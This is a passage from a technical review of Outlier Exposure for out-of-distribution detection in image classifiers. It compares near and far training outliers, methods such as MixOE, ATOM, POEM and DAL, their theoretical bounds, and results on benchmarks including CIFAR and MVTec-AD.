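On both networks, the near images helped most, followed by CIFAR-10 and then house numbers, although CIFAR-10 beat house numbers by only 0.2 points on the Wide ResNet. The ResNet-50's baseline of 79.52% is identical to its classification accuracy, which may be a copying error, so the Wide ResNet's gain of 3.8 points is the more reliable figure. Near outliers also helped most in detecting house numbers, a distant kind of anomaly. The ResNet-50's AUROC there was 81.0% without outliers, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 and 87.0% with the near images. Classification accuracy fell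 by less than one point in all these runs.

To make the near images, Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-100 and added two terms to its objective. One term rewards images that resemble the training images in the activations of a pre-trained network. The other rewards images on which six classifiers of different designs disagree, measured by

$$\mathbb{H}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{H}[p_t]$$

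Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $t$, $T$ is the number of classifiers, and $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. If all six classifiers give probability 0.5 to each of the same two classes, the two parts cancel and the result is 0. If three give probability 1 to one class and three give probability 1 to another, each classifier has zero entropy but their average does not, and the result is 0.69 with natural logarithms.

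The researchers kept only images that scored between 0.4 and 0.8, because lower-scoring images probably belong to the training classes and higher-scoring ones are too unlike them. Most of the images they kept contain patches of familiar classes in an odd order and show no recognisable object. Rafiee and colleagues did not have the same success with photographs cut into four pieces and rearranged, perhaps because these have visible seams, unlike generated images.

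Variety probably increases along with nearness from row to row, since SVHN shows ten digits and CIFAR-10 shows ten kinds of object, whereas the generated images draw on all 100 training classes. The comparison also lacks a large set of varied web photographs, the usual choice for OE, so it shows only that near images beat two narrow sets of real ones. In the 2018 experiments, CIFAR-10 outliers had hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

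### Telling one bird species from another

The need for near outliers is clearest when the training classes are very similar to each other. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests of this case, one each from collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each test, the classifier learned 90 to 200 classes and had to reject 12 to 55 held-out classes from the same collection, such as unfamiliar bird species. It also had to reject images from the other three collections, which is much easier.

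The outliers were web photographs collected by searching for the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.9 million, and used at most 70,000 of these for training. They started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it on the normal classes, and then fine-tuned it with outliers for ten epochs.

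The table gives the percentage of anomalies each detector caught while accepting 95% of normal images. This equals 100% minus FPR95 when normal images are the positive class. Each figure is an average over three random choices of the held-out classes.

| Normal classes | Other collections: MSP | OE | MixOE | Held-out classes: MSP | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
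| Cars | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

Ordinary OE made a detector trained only on birds much better at rejecting cars, but slightly worse at rejecting birds from held-out classes. To see why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the images in the network's feature space. The web photographs used as training outliers surrounded the region where images from the other collections lay. The held-out classes covered a wider area, often next to or inside the clusters of normal classes, where there were few training outliers. Choosing the hardest photographs from the same pool gave worse results than ordinary OE on held-out classes of aircraft, cars and birds, presumably because even the hardest photograph in a pool without birds is still far from a bird.

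Their own method, MixOE, creates nearer outliers by mixing each web photograph with a training image. One version blends the pixels, and the other, which the table shows, pastes part of one image into the other. If the training image makes up a share λ of the mixture, the target is

$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,y_{in}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where $y_{in}$ is the correct label of the training image and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. With 150 classes and an even mixture, the network learns to give the right class about 50% and every other class 0.3%. Confidence should then fall gradually as an image moves away from the training classes, instead of dropping suddenly somewhere beyond them.

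MixOE improved detection of the held-out classes on all four collections while using half as many outliers per batch as OE. It also raised classification accuracy by about one point, perhaps because the mixtures act as extra training data for classes with only tens of images each. Part of the gain in detection comes from mixing alone, since training on mixtures of two normal images, without any outliers, also improved detection of the held-out classes, though by less. The detector is still weak and accepts nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar bird species. On images from the other collections, MixOE did worse than OE for birds (91.9% against 98.0%).

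MixOE's graded targets may matter as much as the distance of its outliers. *AOE* (2026) argues that OE's uniform target is too severe for outliers related to the training classes. A pickup truck resembles a truck, and training the network to give its image equal probabilities of "truck" and "frog" removes that information. The paper proposes softening the network's own prediction instead, by dividing its logits by a finite number called a temperature. So when near outliers fail in plain OE, the uniform target may be part of the cause, along with the images.

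Tasks with fine-grained classes also avoid an ambiguity in broader benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a classifier trained on cats should reject a leopard or recognise it as a kind of cat. Either answer is defensible, so a near outlier for a broad class may teach the network to reject something a user would want it to accept. In a fine-grained task, a new bird species is clearly unknown to a classifier whose classes are individual species. But suitable outliers are scarce for these tasks. *BootOOD* (2025) raises this objection to OE, noting that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions between the training classes. Its method avoids the problem by making artificial outliers from the network's features of normal data.

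### Why outliers around the boundary can help

A mathematical model by Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, shows what near outliers could contribute in principle. Normal data comes from one Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with centre $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. When $d$ is large, nearly all such points lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The anomalies can have any distribution, as long as almost all of them lie further from the centre than

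$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt{d}+\sigma\gamma+\epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the gap between normal data and anomalies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make to any one coordinate. The detector is a ball that accepts every point within a certain radius of a chosen centre.

Without outliers, the detector estimates the centre by averaging normal examples. The average of $n$ examples differs from the true centre by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. This error must be at most about $\sigma\gamma$, so the detector needs roughly $d/\gamma^2$ normal examples.

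With outliers spread over a sphere just outside the normal data, roughly $d/\gamma^4$ normal examples are enough. The algorithm centers a ball on a rough average of the normal examples, then moves it to where it contains the fewest outliers. If the ball is too far to the left, it contains outliers on the left, so the algorithm moves it right. A very distant outlier falls outside every ball the algorithm considers, so it doesn't help choose between them. With 10,000 dimensions and a $\gamma$ of about 3.2, the number of normal examples needed falls from roughly 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

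The saving may require a great many outliers. The general proof assumes a number that grows like $e^{C\gamma^4}$ for some constant $C$. In this example $\gamma^4$ is 100, so the guarantee requires an astronomically large outlier set unless $C$ is tiny. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues note that if the near outliers cover the sphere evenly, about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ are enough, where $\nu$ is the share of the pool near the boundary. If that share is a tenth, the example needs around 100,000 outliers.

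The model is far simpler than a real image classifier. It has a single round cluster of normal data (though Chen and colleagues say the analysis extends to several), a detector that already has the right shape, and outliers on every side. The conclusion is also about needing less normal data, whereas most experiments keep the normal data fixed and measure how well the detector works. It is therefore most relevant to tasks with few images per class, such as the bird task.

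### What hard outliers leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving difficult outliers more weight in the loss with online hard example mining. The detector improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on those without realistic local detail, such as noise. They give no figures for this experiment, but the pattern is plausible, because extra weight on difficult outliers leaves less for the others, which may be what trains a network to give low confidence to images that contain nothing familiar.

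Other work on near anomalies also has weaker results on far ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) generates artificial outliers, mainly to detect near anomalies, and describes its method as "competitive rather than dominant" on the usual far test sets. ASH, which adjusts a trained network at test time, had a higher AUROC on textures for CIFAR-100, and VOS was slightly ahead on scenes. Jung and colleagues go further and argue that outliers generated close to the normal data don't have enough of the characteristics of true anomalies. In Mukhoti and colleagues' result on house numbers, however, near outliers were the best preparation for a distant anomaly. Training on near outliers can therefore help with distant anomalies, but it can't be relied on to do so.

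A small experiment with corrupted images suggests that training on near outliers also helps detect distant ones when both differ from the normal data in the same way. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) used CIFAR-10 images as normal data and corrupted versions of the same images as outliers and anomalies. Training on mild corruption and testing on severe corruption of the same type gave an average AUROC of 98%. The reverse gave an average of 89%, and 65% for the worst type of corruption. Severe corruption is easier to detect anyway, so the test sets may explain part of the gap. Corruption also doesn't change an image's label, so a classifier that follows the label-based definition of OOD should accept these images.

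### A surface cue and a meaning cue

A small example shows why the kind of difference between outliers and normal data can matter more than its size. Suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers. The surface cue reflects how the picture was produced, for example through traces left by resizing, and the meaning cue reflects what the picture shows. Both cues have a standard deviation of 1 within each group of images. Normal images centre on (0, 0), with the surface cue first, and test anomalies centre on (0, 3), so the two groups differ on average only in what they show.

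A linear detector learns the direction from the normal images to the outliers, and scores each image by how far it lies in that direction. If the outliers centre on $(a, b)$ and there are plenty of them, its AUROC on the test anomalies is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{3b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Centre of the outliers | Distance from normal data | Difference | AUROC on the test anomalies |
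|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6.0 | Surface only | 50% |
| (6, 3) | 6.7 | Surface and meaning | 83% |
| (0, 3) | 3.0 | Meaning only | 98% |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | Meaning only, slightly | 98%, with unlimited images |

The outliers at (6, 0) are easy to separate from normal images, but the detector learns nothing about meaning from them. The outliers at (6, 3) show the same kind of unfamiliar content as the test anomalies, but the detector gives the surface cue twice the weight of the meaning cue, and the surface cue only adds noise to the test. Removing the surface difference from those outliers would move them to (0, 3) and raise the AUROC to 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly preprocessed their outlier text to look more like the training text, and detection improved.

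*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers. When outliers come from a different dataset than the normal images, the detector tends to overfit to differences between the datasets, which may not exist between the normal images and later anomalies. Outliers that look similar to the training data give the network fewer such differences to learn, which is a good reason to prefer them. This reason applies to similarity in appearance, not in subject matter.

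The detector can learn exactly the right direction from outliers at (0, 0.5), but only if it has enough of them. With eight outliers and eight normal images, the estimated difference between the two group averages has a random error of $\sqrt{1/8+1/8}=0.5$ in each cue, as large as the difference itself. The detector then often learns a mostly random direction. Its average AUROC falls to about 80%, and about one time in six it ranks anomalies worse than chance. Outliers at (0, 3) are six times as far away, so the same error barely changes the learned direction and the AUROC stays at about 98%. To estimate the direction equally well from the nearer outliers, the detector would need 36 times as many images, or 288 per group.

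This may partly explain why images with colours like those of the normal class were more common among the worst choices in the single-outlier search. Most differences between a single near outlier and the normal images are accidental, and the network can't separate these from the differences that matter.

The example uses a linear detector, whose ranking depends only on direction, so it can't show the benefit of a boundary that fits closely around the normal data. It also can't explain MixOE's gains. Blending an outlier at (6, 3) evenly with normal images moves it to (3, 1.5), which is nearer but in the same direction, so the gains must come from something else, such as curved boundaries or MixOE's graded targets.

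### Is an intermediate distance best?

Testing whether some distance works best requires varying how far the outliers are from the training classes while keeping their number the same. Chen and colleagues did this with the tiny-images pool. In each epoch they drew 400,000 candidates, ranked them by how clearly the current network recognised them as outliers, and trained on 100,000 consecutive images from the ranking. They varied how many of the hardest candidates to skip. Distance here means the network's own score, which may not match what people would call near.

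The table gives the share of anomalies wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal images, averaged over six test sets. To protect the detector from attacks, Chen and colleagues also altered half of the outliers in each batch to make them harder to reject, but the test images used here are unaltered.

| Hardest candidates skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
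| 12.5% | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 25% | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 75% | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The best outliers for both CIFAR datasets were fairly hard but not the hardest, while the hardest were best for SVHN. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the pool, which contains pictures much like CIFAR's training images but few like house numbers. The hardest candidates for a CIFAR classifier therefore include some images it should accept. When they switched to a pool with far fewer near-duplicates, a small-image version of ImageNet, the hardest outliers were best for all three classifiers. So moderately hard outliers seem to have worked best for CIFAR more because the pool was contaminated than because of any general rule about distance.

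On CIFAR-100, though, random outliers gave an error of 51.5%, worse than any of the five slices. Distance alone can't easily explain this, because a random draw contains images from every part of the ranking. The best distance was also hard to find in advance. Chen and colleagues chose it with a separate validation set and settled on skipping 50% for CIFAR-100, although skipping 12.5% would have done better on the test anomalies.

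*POEM* (2022) provides a closer comparison of near and random outliers. Its experiments selected 50,000 outliers from a pool of 400,000 small ImageNet pictures and trained every outlier-based method for 100 epochs on the same network. With an energy-based loss and randomly chosen outliers, the network wrongly accepted 4.6% of anomalies on CIFAR-10 and 19.3% on CIFAR-100. NTOM, the version of Chen and colleagues' method that doesn't alter the outliers, always uses those closest to the current boundary. Its error rates were 4.4% and 20.0%, so choosing the nearest outliers had almost no benefit over choosing them at random.

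POEM's selection improved on NTOM by 42.0% and 24.2% in relative terms, which works out at about 2.5% and 15.1%. It uses the same loss as the random selection, so the gain over random outliers probably comes from the choice of images. POEM also looks for outliers near the boundary, but allows for uncertainty about where the boundary is. Before each round, it draws one plausible boundary at random from those consistent with the data so far and picks the outliers closest to it. Over many rounds, this covers more of the region around the normal data than repeatedly picking the images nearest to a single estimated boundary. The advantage may not carry over to smaller pools, since Zhu and colleagues found POEM worse than plain OE when both drew from Tiny ImageNet.

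Jiang and colleagues combine nearness with variety more directly. Their method, DOS, groups the candidate outliers by their features at each training step and takes the most informative one from each group. They report reducing the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by up to 25.79% with 300K Random Images. Variety may help because the nearest outliers can all resemble the same few training classes, leaving a detector trained only on them with little information about the rest. This fits their earlier finding that outliers from a single group do badly.

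*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 other ImageNet classes as outliers, which should remove most of the surface differences between datasets. Plain OE reached an AUROC of 85.8%, while the paper's new method had a worse AUROC (80.8%) but a better FPR95. Both methods used the same outliers, so the comparison doesn't show whether closer outliers teach more than distant ones.

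*RODEO* (2025) claims that OE is highly sensitive to the distance between outliers and normal data, and it uses that claim as the basis for a method of resisting adversarial attacks. A diffusion model gradually turns normal images into near outliers, guided by text labels for what they should become. Because some images may not change enough to count as outliers, a final filter compares them with text descriptions and discards any that still belong to the normal class.

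## Must the training outliers resemble the anomalies met later?

Training outliers don't have to resemble later anomalies that have little in common with the training classes. A network trained with photographs as outliers can learn to reject emojis, letters and noise. Resemblance matters much more when an anomaly shares most of the features the network uses to recognise its own classes, such as a scratched bottle when the network was trained on intact ones. In that case, using photographs of unrelated things as outliers helps little and makes some detectors worse.

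### Emojis, letters and house numbers

The best-known evidence comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as outliers. They tested it on icons and emojis, excluding icons of numbers, and on photographed letters, excluding those that look like digits, such as "O". The table compares these results with those of two other classifiers. FPR95 is the share of normal images falsely flagged when 95% of anomalies are detected.

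| Training classes | Outliers | Test anomalies | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny images | Icons and emojis | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| House numbers | Tiny images | Letters | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| 365 scene types | ImageNet-22K | Icons and emojis | 59.1% | 0.0% |
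| 365 scene types | ImageNet-22K | Textures | 84.1% | 49.9% |
| 365 scene types | ImageNet-22K | Standard ImageNet classes | 86.3% | 65.3% |
| 365 scene types | ImageNet-22K | 69 other scene types | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The house-number classifier had an easy task, since its AUROC on the emojis was already 96.4% without outliers. The scene classifier is better evidence because it did much worse without them. Its outliers were photographs from ImageNet-22K, excluding the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. OE eliminated its false alarms on the emoji test, but when the anomalies came from the standard ImageNet classes, it still flagged 65.3% of normal images. The ImageNet test photographs come from the same collection as the outliers and resemble them far more than emojis do.

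An anomaly's resemblance to the training outliers was therefore a poor predictor of how much OE helped this classifier. Its similarity to the training classes was a better predictor. An emoji has almost nothing in common with a kitchen, but a photograph of a stove shows part of a kitchen, and an unfamiliar type of room may differ from a kitchen only in details.

OE also helped PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is and has no classes, detect anomalies unlike its training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, it gave house numbers higher probabilities than CIFAR-10's own images, so its AUROC for detecting them was 15.8%, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning it for two epochs to give normal images a higher probability than outliers, by a set margin, raised that AUROC to 75.8%. The gain was smaller on noise made only of extreme pixel values, from 44.2%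 to 56.5%.

Some apparent failures come from the score, not the outliers. For a classifier of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, OE raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 33.7% to 76.5% when images were scored by their top probability (MSP), which is still poor. The same OE-trained network reached 97.1% when Hendrycks and colleagues scored each image by comparing all its probabilities with the uniform distribution. So the network had learned to treat noise differently from its own classes, but much of the difference did not show up in the top probability.

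### Factory defects and textures

Industrial inspection is a much harder case. MVTec-AD contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. A detector trains on intact items of one kind and must flag damaged ones. Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet-22K photographs as training outliers and averaged the results of two runs for each kind. The table gives their results separately for the five materials (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and the ten objects, such as bottles and screws.

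| AUROC | Deep SVDD, no outliers | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five materials | 64.3% | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| Ten objects | 63.8% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| All 15 categories | 64.0% | 70.1% | 66.1% |

A specialised method that relies on a pre-trained network scores around 99%, so random photographs gave HSC only about a sixth of the improvement needed to match it. About four fifths of that gain came from the materials. On tiles, HSC rose from 63.7% to 95.3%. On the ten objects, HSC gained less than two points and BCE lost about one.

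If the scores of intact and damaged items follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 65.6% means that damage raises the average score by about 0.6 standard deviations, while an AUROC of 99% corresponds to a rise of 3.3 standard deviations. The HSC detector for objects therefore responds to damage, but only weakly compared with the ordinary variation between intact items.

The training task probably explains why. To tell an intact screw from an ImageNet photograph, the network can use the plain background, the metallic grey or the long thin shape. A damaged screw has all of these, so the task doesn't require the network to learn what a damaged thread looks like. But a crack or stain on a tile adds edges and blotches to a regular surface, and ordinary photographs are full of both. This would make the outliers resemble tile defects in this respect, although they look nothing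 like tiles overall.

Several leading methods on MVTec-AD use artificial defects, designed to resemble the anomalies, as training outliers. Their success is some evidence that resemblance helps, but these methods also differ from plain OE in other ways.

Textures fall between factory defects and ordinary photographs. Liznerski and colleagues ran a one-vs-rest test on the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 classes such as "cracked" and "braided". Deep SVDD, which trains without outliers, scored 56.8% AUROC, while HSC and BCE, which train with them, scored 72.7% and 73.3%. The gain of about 16 points was smaller than the gain of about 31 on CIFAR-10, and most of it came from the first few images. The detector seems to quickly learn something general from ImageNet photographs about what a texture class is not, and then gains little from more of them.

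### When outliers make other anomalies harder to catch

The MVTec-AD averages hide some losses. HSC scored lower than Deep SVDD on six of the 15 categories, all of them objects. On bottles the AUROC fell from 83.0% to 73.6%, and on zippers from 70.8% to 60.3%. BCE scored lower than Deep SVDD on eight categories. HSC without outliers is essentially Deep SVDD, so the photographs are the most likely cause, although some results varied widely between the two runs (the standard deviation for HSC on zippers was 10.5 points). Separating screws or bottles from photographs may be so easy that the network stops relying on fine details, including those that reveal damage.

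Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show more clearly that information about one kind of anomaly can hurt detection of another. Using a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, they scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. They then kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for one set of anomalies, photographs of ImageNet classes outside the standard thousand. Detection of that set improved, but detection of textures and wildlife photographs became significantly worse.

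This experiment does not test OE, because the network was not trained on outliers. But OE also strengthens the features that separate normal images from one set of outliers, and a different anomaly may depend on features that OE weakens. The two-dimensional example with outliers on one side of the normal data had the same problem because the detector learned only the horizontal direction and missed anomalies above the origin.

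A second experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to OE. They trained a small classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with a third class for anything unfamiliar, using cups and skyscrapers as its training examples. They tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and measured semantic distance by comparing the class names using BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. The classifier put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the third class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

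The pattern is plausible, but this is an extreme case. Any practical set contains far more than two kinds of outlier, and the results on variety suggest that a set with only two would generalise badly. The distance measure is also questionable for one example. The mice in CIFAR-100 are animals, but a language model may place "mouse" near "keyboard" because the word can also mean the computer accessory.

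The extra class also differs from OE's usual objective, which spreads an outlier's probability evenly over the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a "reject" class with OE improved detection, but by less than an ordinary classifier trained with OE. Li and colleagues' experiment may therefore make outlier training look more dependent on resemblance than it is.

### The cost on unusual images of familiar things

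Li and colleagues mainly object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known class an image belongs to, whereas the detector must determine whether it belongs to any of them. A blurry photo of a pet that could be a cat or a dog gets an uncertain prediction even though it is ID. OE trains the network to give uncertain predictions for outliers too, and they argue that this mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty.

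This objection is strongest for classifiers with very few classes. If the only classes are cat and dog, the ideal output for an outlier is 50% for each, the same as for an ambiguous pet. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each, while an ambiguous pet still gets about 50% for each of two classes, so MSP can separate them. The objection is therefore weaker for the ten-class and hundred-class benchmarks that most OE results come from.

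Li and colleagues also ran OE directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 256 outliers for every 128 normal images and a weight of 0.5 on the outlier loss. They compared it with the same network trained normally. Their outlier set was TIN-597, whose name suggests 597 classes of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so it cannot be Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The test anomalies were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, house numbers, textures and scenes. OE improved detection on most of them but not on MNIST.

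They attribute the exception to how much handwritten digits differ from natural photographs. Distance alone can't explain it, because emojis and noise also differ greatly from photographs and OE helped with both in the 2018 experiments. Still, Regmi's CIFAR-10 detector with OE was also much weaker on handwritten digits than on house numbers.

The more serious finding concerns images that show CIFAR-10's classes but look different from its photographs. Li and colleagues used three sets of these:

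- the nine classes that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes
- CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression

They report that OE lowered accuracy on these sets by over 10%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell significantly.

A classifier with low confidence can still be correct, because the correct class can still have the highest probability by a small margin. Accuracy can fall when the network learns to remove that margin. Suppose that 20% of the shifted images look enough like outliers for the network to give nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes. If accuracy on those images drops from 70% to 10%, which is chance, overall accuracy drops by 12 points, even if the other 80% are unaffected.

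The source of the outliers may add to the loss. The outliers apparently come from ImageNet, as do the STL-10 images and many of those in CINIC-10. If the network learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs by some trace of their processing, it would also become unsure about an ImageNet photograph of a dog. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images have no such trace, so this could explain only part of the loss. Training with outliers from an unrelated source would show how much of the loss it explains.

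The training recipe probably matters as well. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network from scratch with OE lowered its error on ordinary test images from 5.16% to 4.26%, while fine-tuning a normally trained network with OE raised the error only to 5.27%. Their network, outliers and schedule all differed from those of Li and colleagues, so OE evidently need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They did not measure accuracy on shifted images, and a network could stay accurate on ordinary images while becoming much less accurate on blurred or snowy ones.

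The loss is less dangerous in a system that passes uncertain images to a person, because the system doesn't act on its near-random guesses, but it does give the person more work. If a hospital changes its scanner, for example, a model trained with OE might refer many images that a normally trained model would have classified correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that designers should decide whether they want a model to cope with such changes or to flag them.

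### A bound on the distribution gap

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector's risk as its classification loss on normal data, $R_I$, plus α times its OE loss on the anomalies it will meet, $R_O$. Training can only reduce $R_A$, the OE loss on the auxiliary outliers, in place of $R_O$. The difference between $R_O$ and $R_A$ depends on the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance the outliers would have to be moved to match the distribution of the anomalies.

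The argument starts by pairing each anomaly with an outlier in the cheapest way. Assume that the OE loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. The loss on an anomaly then exceeds the loss on its partner by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and averaging over all the pairs gives

$$R_O \le R_A + L\,W$$

With $n$ normal examples and $m$ outliers, the risk of the trained network $\hat w$ is then, with high probability,

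$$R_D(\hat w)\le \min_w\left[R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\right]+\alpha L\,W+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

Here number and resemblance appear as separate terms. Increasing the number of outliers from 1,000 to 50,000 makes the last term about seven times smaller but leaves $W$ unchanged. Past some point, more outliers from the same source barely improve the guarantee. This is consistent with the flat curves on MVTec-AD and textures.

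The bound is an upper limit on the risk, so a large $W$ weakens the guarantee but doesn't imply poor detection. In the two-dimensional example, $W$ is the distance between the centres, because every group has the same spread. The outliers around (3, 0) are 4.2 away from the anomalies around (0, 3) and didn't help detect them. Outliers around (0, 10) would be 7 away, yet they would give a linear detector an AUROC of 98% because they differ from the normal data in the same direction as the anomalies. Emojis and photographs may be a similar case, since they are far apart but differ from house numbers in the same way.

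The assumptions also limit what the bound can show in practice. The bound requires a limit $L$ on how quickly the loss changes with distance, and for a deep network $L$ could be so large that the bound allows almost any error. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training loss and that the outliers are independent draws from one distribution. It applies to an average loss, which can behave differently from AUROC and FPR95. $W$ cannot be calculated in advance because the real anomalies are unknown.

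#### Training on the worst nearby outliers

As a remedy, the same paper proposes DAL, which considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training outliers and trains on the one that gives the highest OE loss. Some distribution in that range is closer to the real anomalies, at a distance of at most $W-\rho$ (or zero if ρ is larger than $W$). With $W$ at 4.2 and ρ at 1, that distance is at most 3.2.

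Searching through all distributions is impossible, but a mathematical equivalence reduces the problem to moving individual outliers. For each outlier $x$, the algorithm looks for a nearby point $x'$ that maximises

$$\ell_{OE}(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)$$

where $c$ is the distance moved and γ is the price of moving. The algorithm adds a small random change to the outlier's features, adjusts it by a few steps in the direction that raises this quantity, and trains on the result. After each batch it raises the price if the outliers have moved further than ρ on average, and lowers it if they have moved less.

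A smaller gap alone does not guarantee a better detector. The worst-case loss is higher than the ordinary loss by up to $L\rho$, and an increase that large would cancel the $L\rho$ reduction in the gap. DAL improves the guarantee only if the network can keep its loss low enough throughout the range that the increase is smaller than the reduction.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, DAL lowered the average FPR95 (presumably the share of anomalies accepted) by 1.99 to 13.46 points compared with plain OE. The theory may explain this improvement, or DAL may simply make the outliers harder to reject, as Zhu and colleagues' DivOE method does. DAL also moves outliers in the network's feature space, and the moved outliers need not resemble real anomalies.

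### Do the gains depend on shared classes?

Benchmark designers usually remove the test images from the outlier set, but other images of the same classes can remain. The tiny-images pool, for example, probably still held other pictures of apples and pickup trucks after Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images. The outliers used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier may therefore have included some of the CIFAR-100 classes later used to test it.

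OE helped least, in relative terms, on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by about a third, compared with more than 80% on house numbers. If shared classes were the main source of the gain, OE should have helped especially on CIFAR-100. But this is weak evidence against an effect of overlap, because CIFAR-100 is also much closer to CIFAR-10 than house numbers are, and a random draw from such a broad pool contains few pictures of any one class.

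Overlap has a clearer effect when the outside data covers the test classes thoroughly. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that some of the best were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes in one of their anomaly sets. For these models, AUROC on that set rose sharply while classification accuracy barely changed. They used labelled pre-training rather than OE, but with either method a high score may come from earlier training on the test classes, which makes it a poor guide to how the model would handle new ones.

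However, OE can work even when the training outliers and test anomalies share no classes. Liznerski and colleagues got fairly good one-vs-rest detection on CIFAR-10 with a single outlier class from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10. A network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was a competitive automobile detector, although none of the test anomalies were beavers. Performance improved as they added more outlier classes, none of which appeared in the test either.

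## What happens when the outlier set contains images of the training classes?

A few images of the training classes do little harm in an outlier set. In experiments on CIFAR, detectors trained with outlier sets that were 10% contaminated did almost as well as those trained with clean outliers. At 95% contamination, OE lost about four fifths of its benefit on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it made detection worse than using no outliers. In theory, contamination lowers a network's confidence on its own classes but still leaves it higher than on anomalies, so the harm must come from differences between real training and the theory.

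### How training classes get into a scraped set

OE treats every image in the outlier set as OOD, but Rafiee and colleagues point out that only human checking can guarantee that every image is. Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images themselves from the tiny-images pool, at most 120,000 of its 79 million pictures, so other photographs of CIFAR classes such as dogs and trucks stayed in.

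Removing the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K keeps images of the training classes out of the outlier set much more effectively for a Tiny ImageNet classifier than for a classifier of 365 scene types. All 200 Tiny ImageNet classes are among the 1,000 removed, but a remaining photograph labelled as a cooking pot may still show a kitchen, which is one of the scene types.

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted the images of CIFAR classes in three popular sets of test anomalies. They first marked whole categories that match a CIFAR class, such as Chihuahuas and golden retrievers for "dog". They then searched the other categories for images that also show a CIFAR class, such as a dog in a bucket.

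| Set of test anomalies | Images | Show a CIFAR-10 class | Show a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 12.1% | 25.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 24.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 3.6% | 7.5% |

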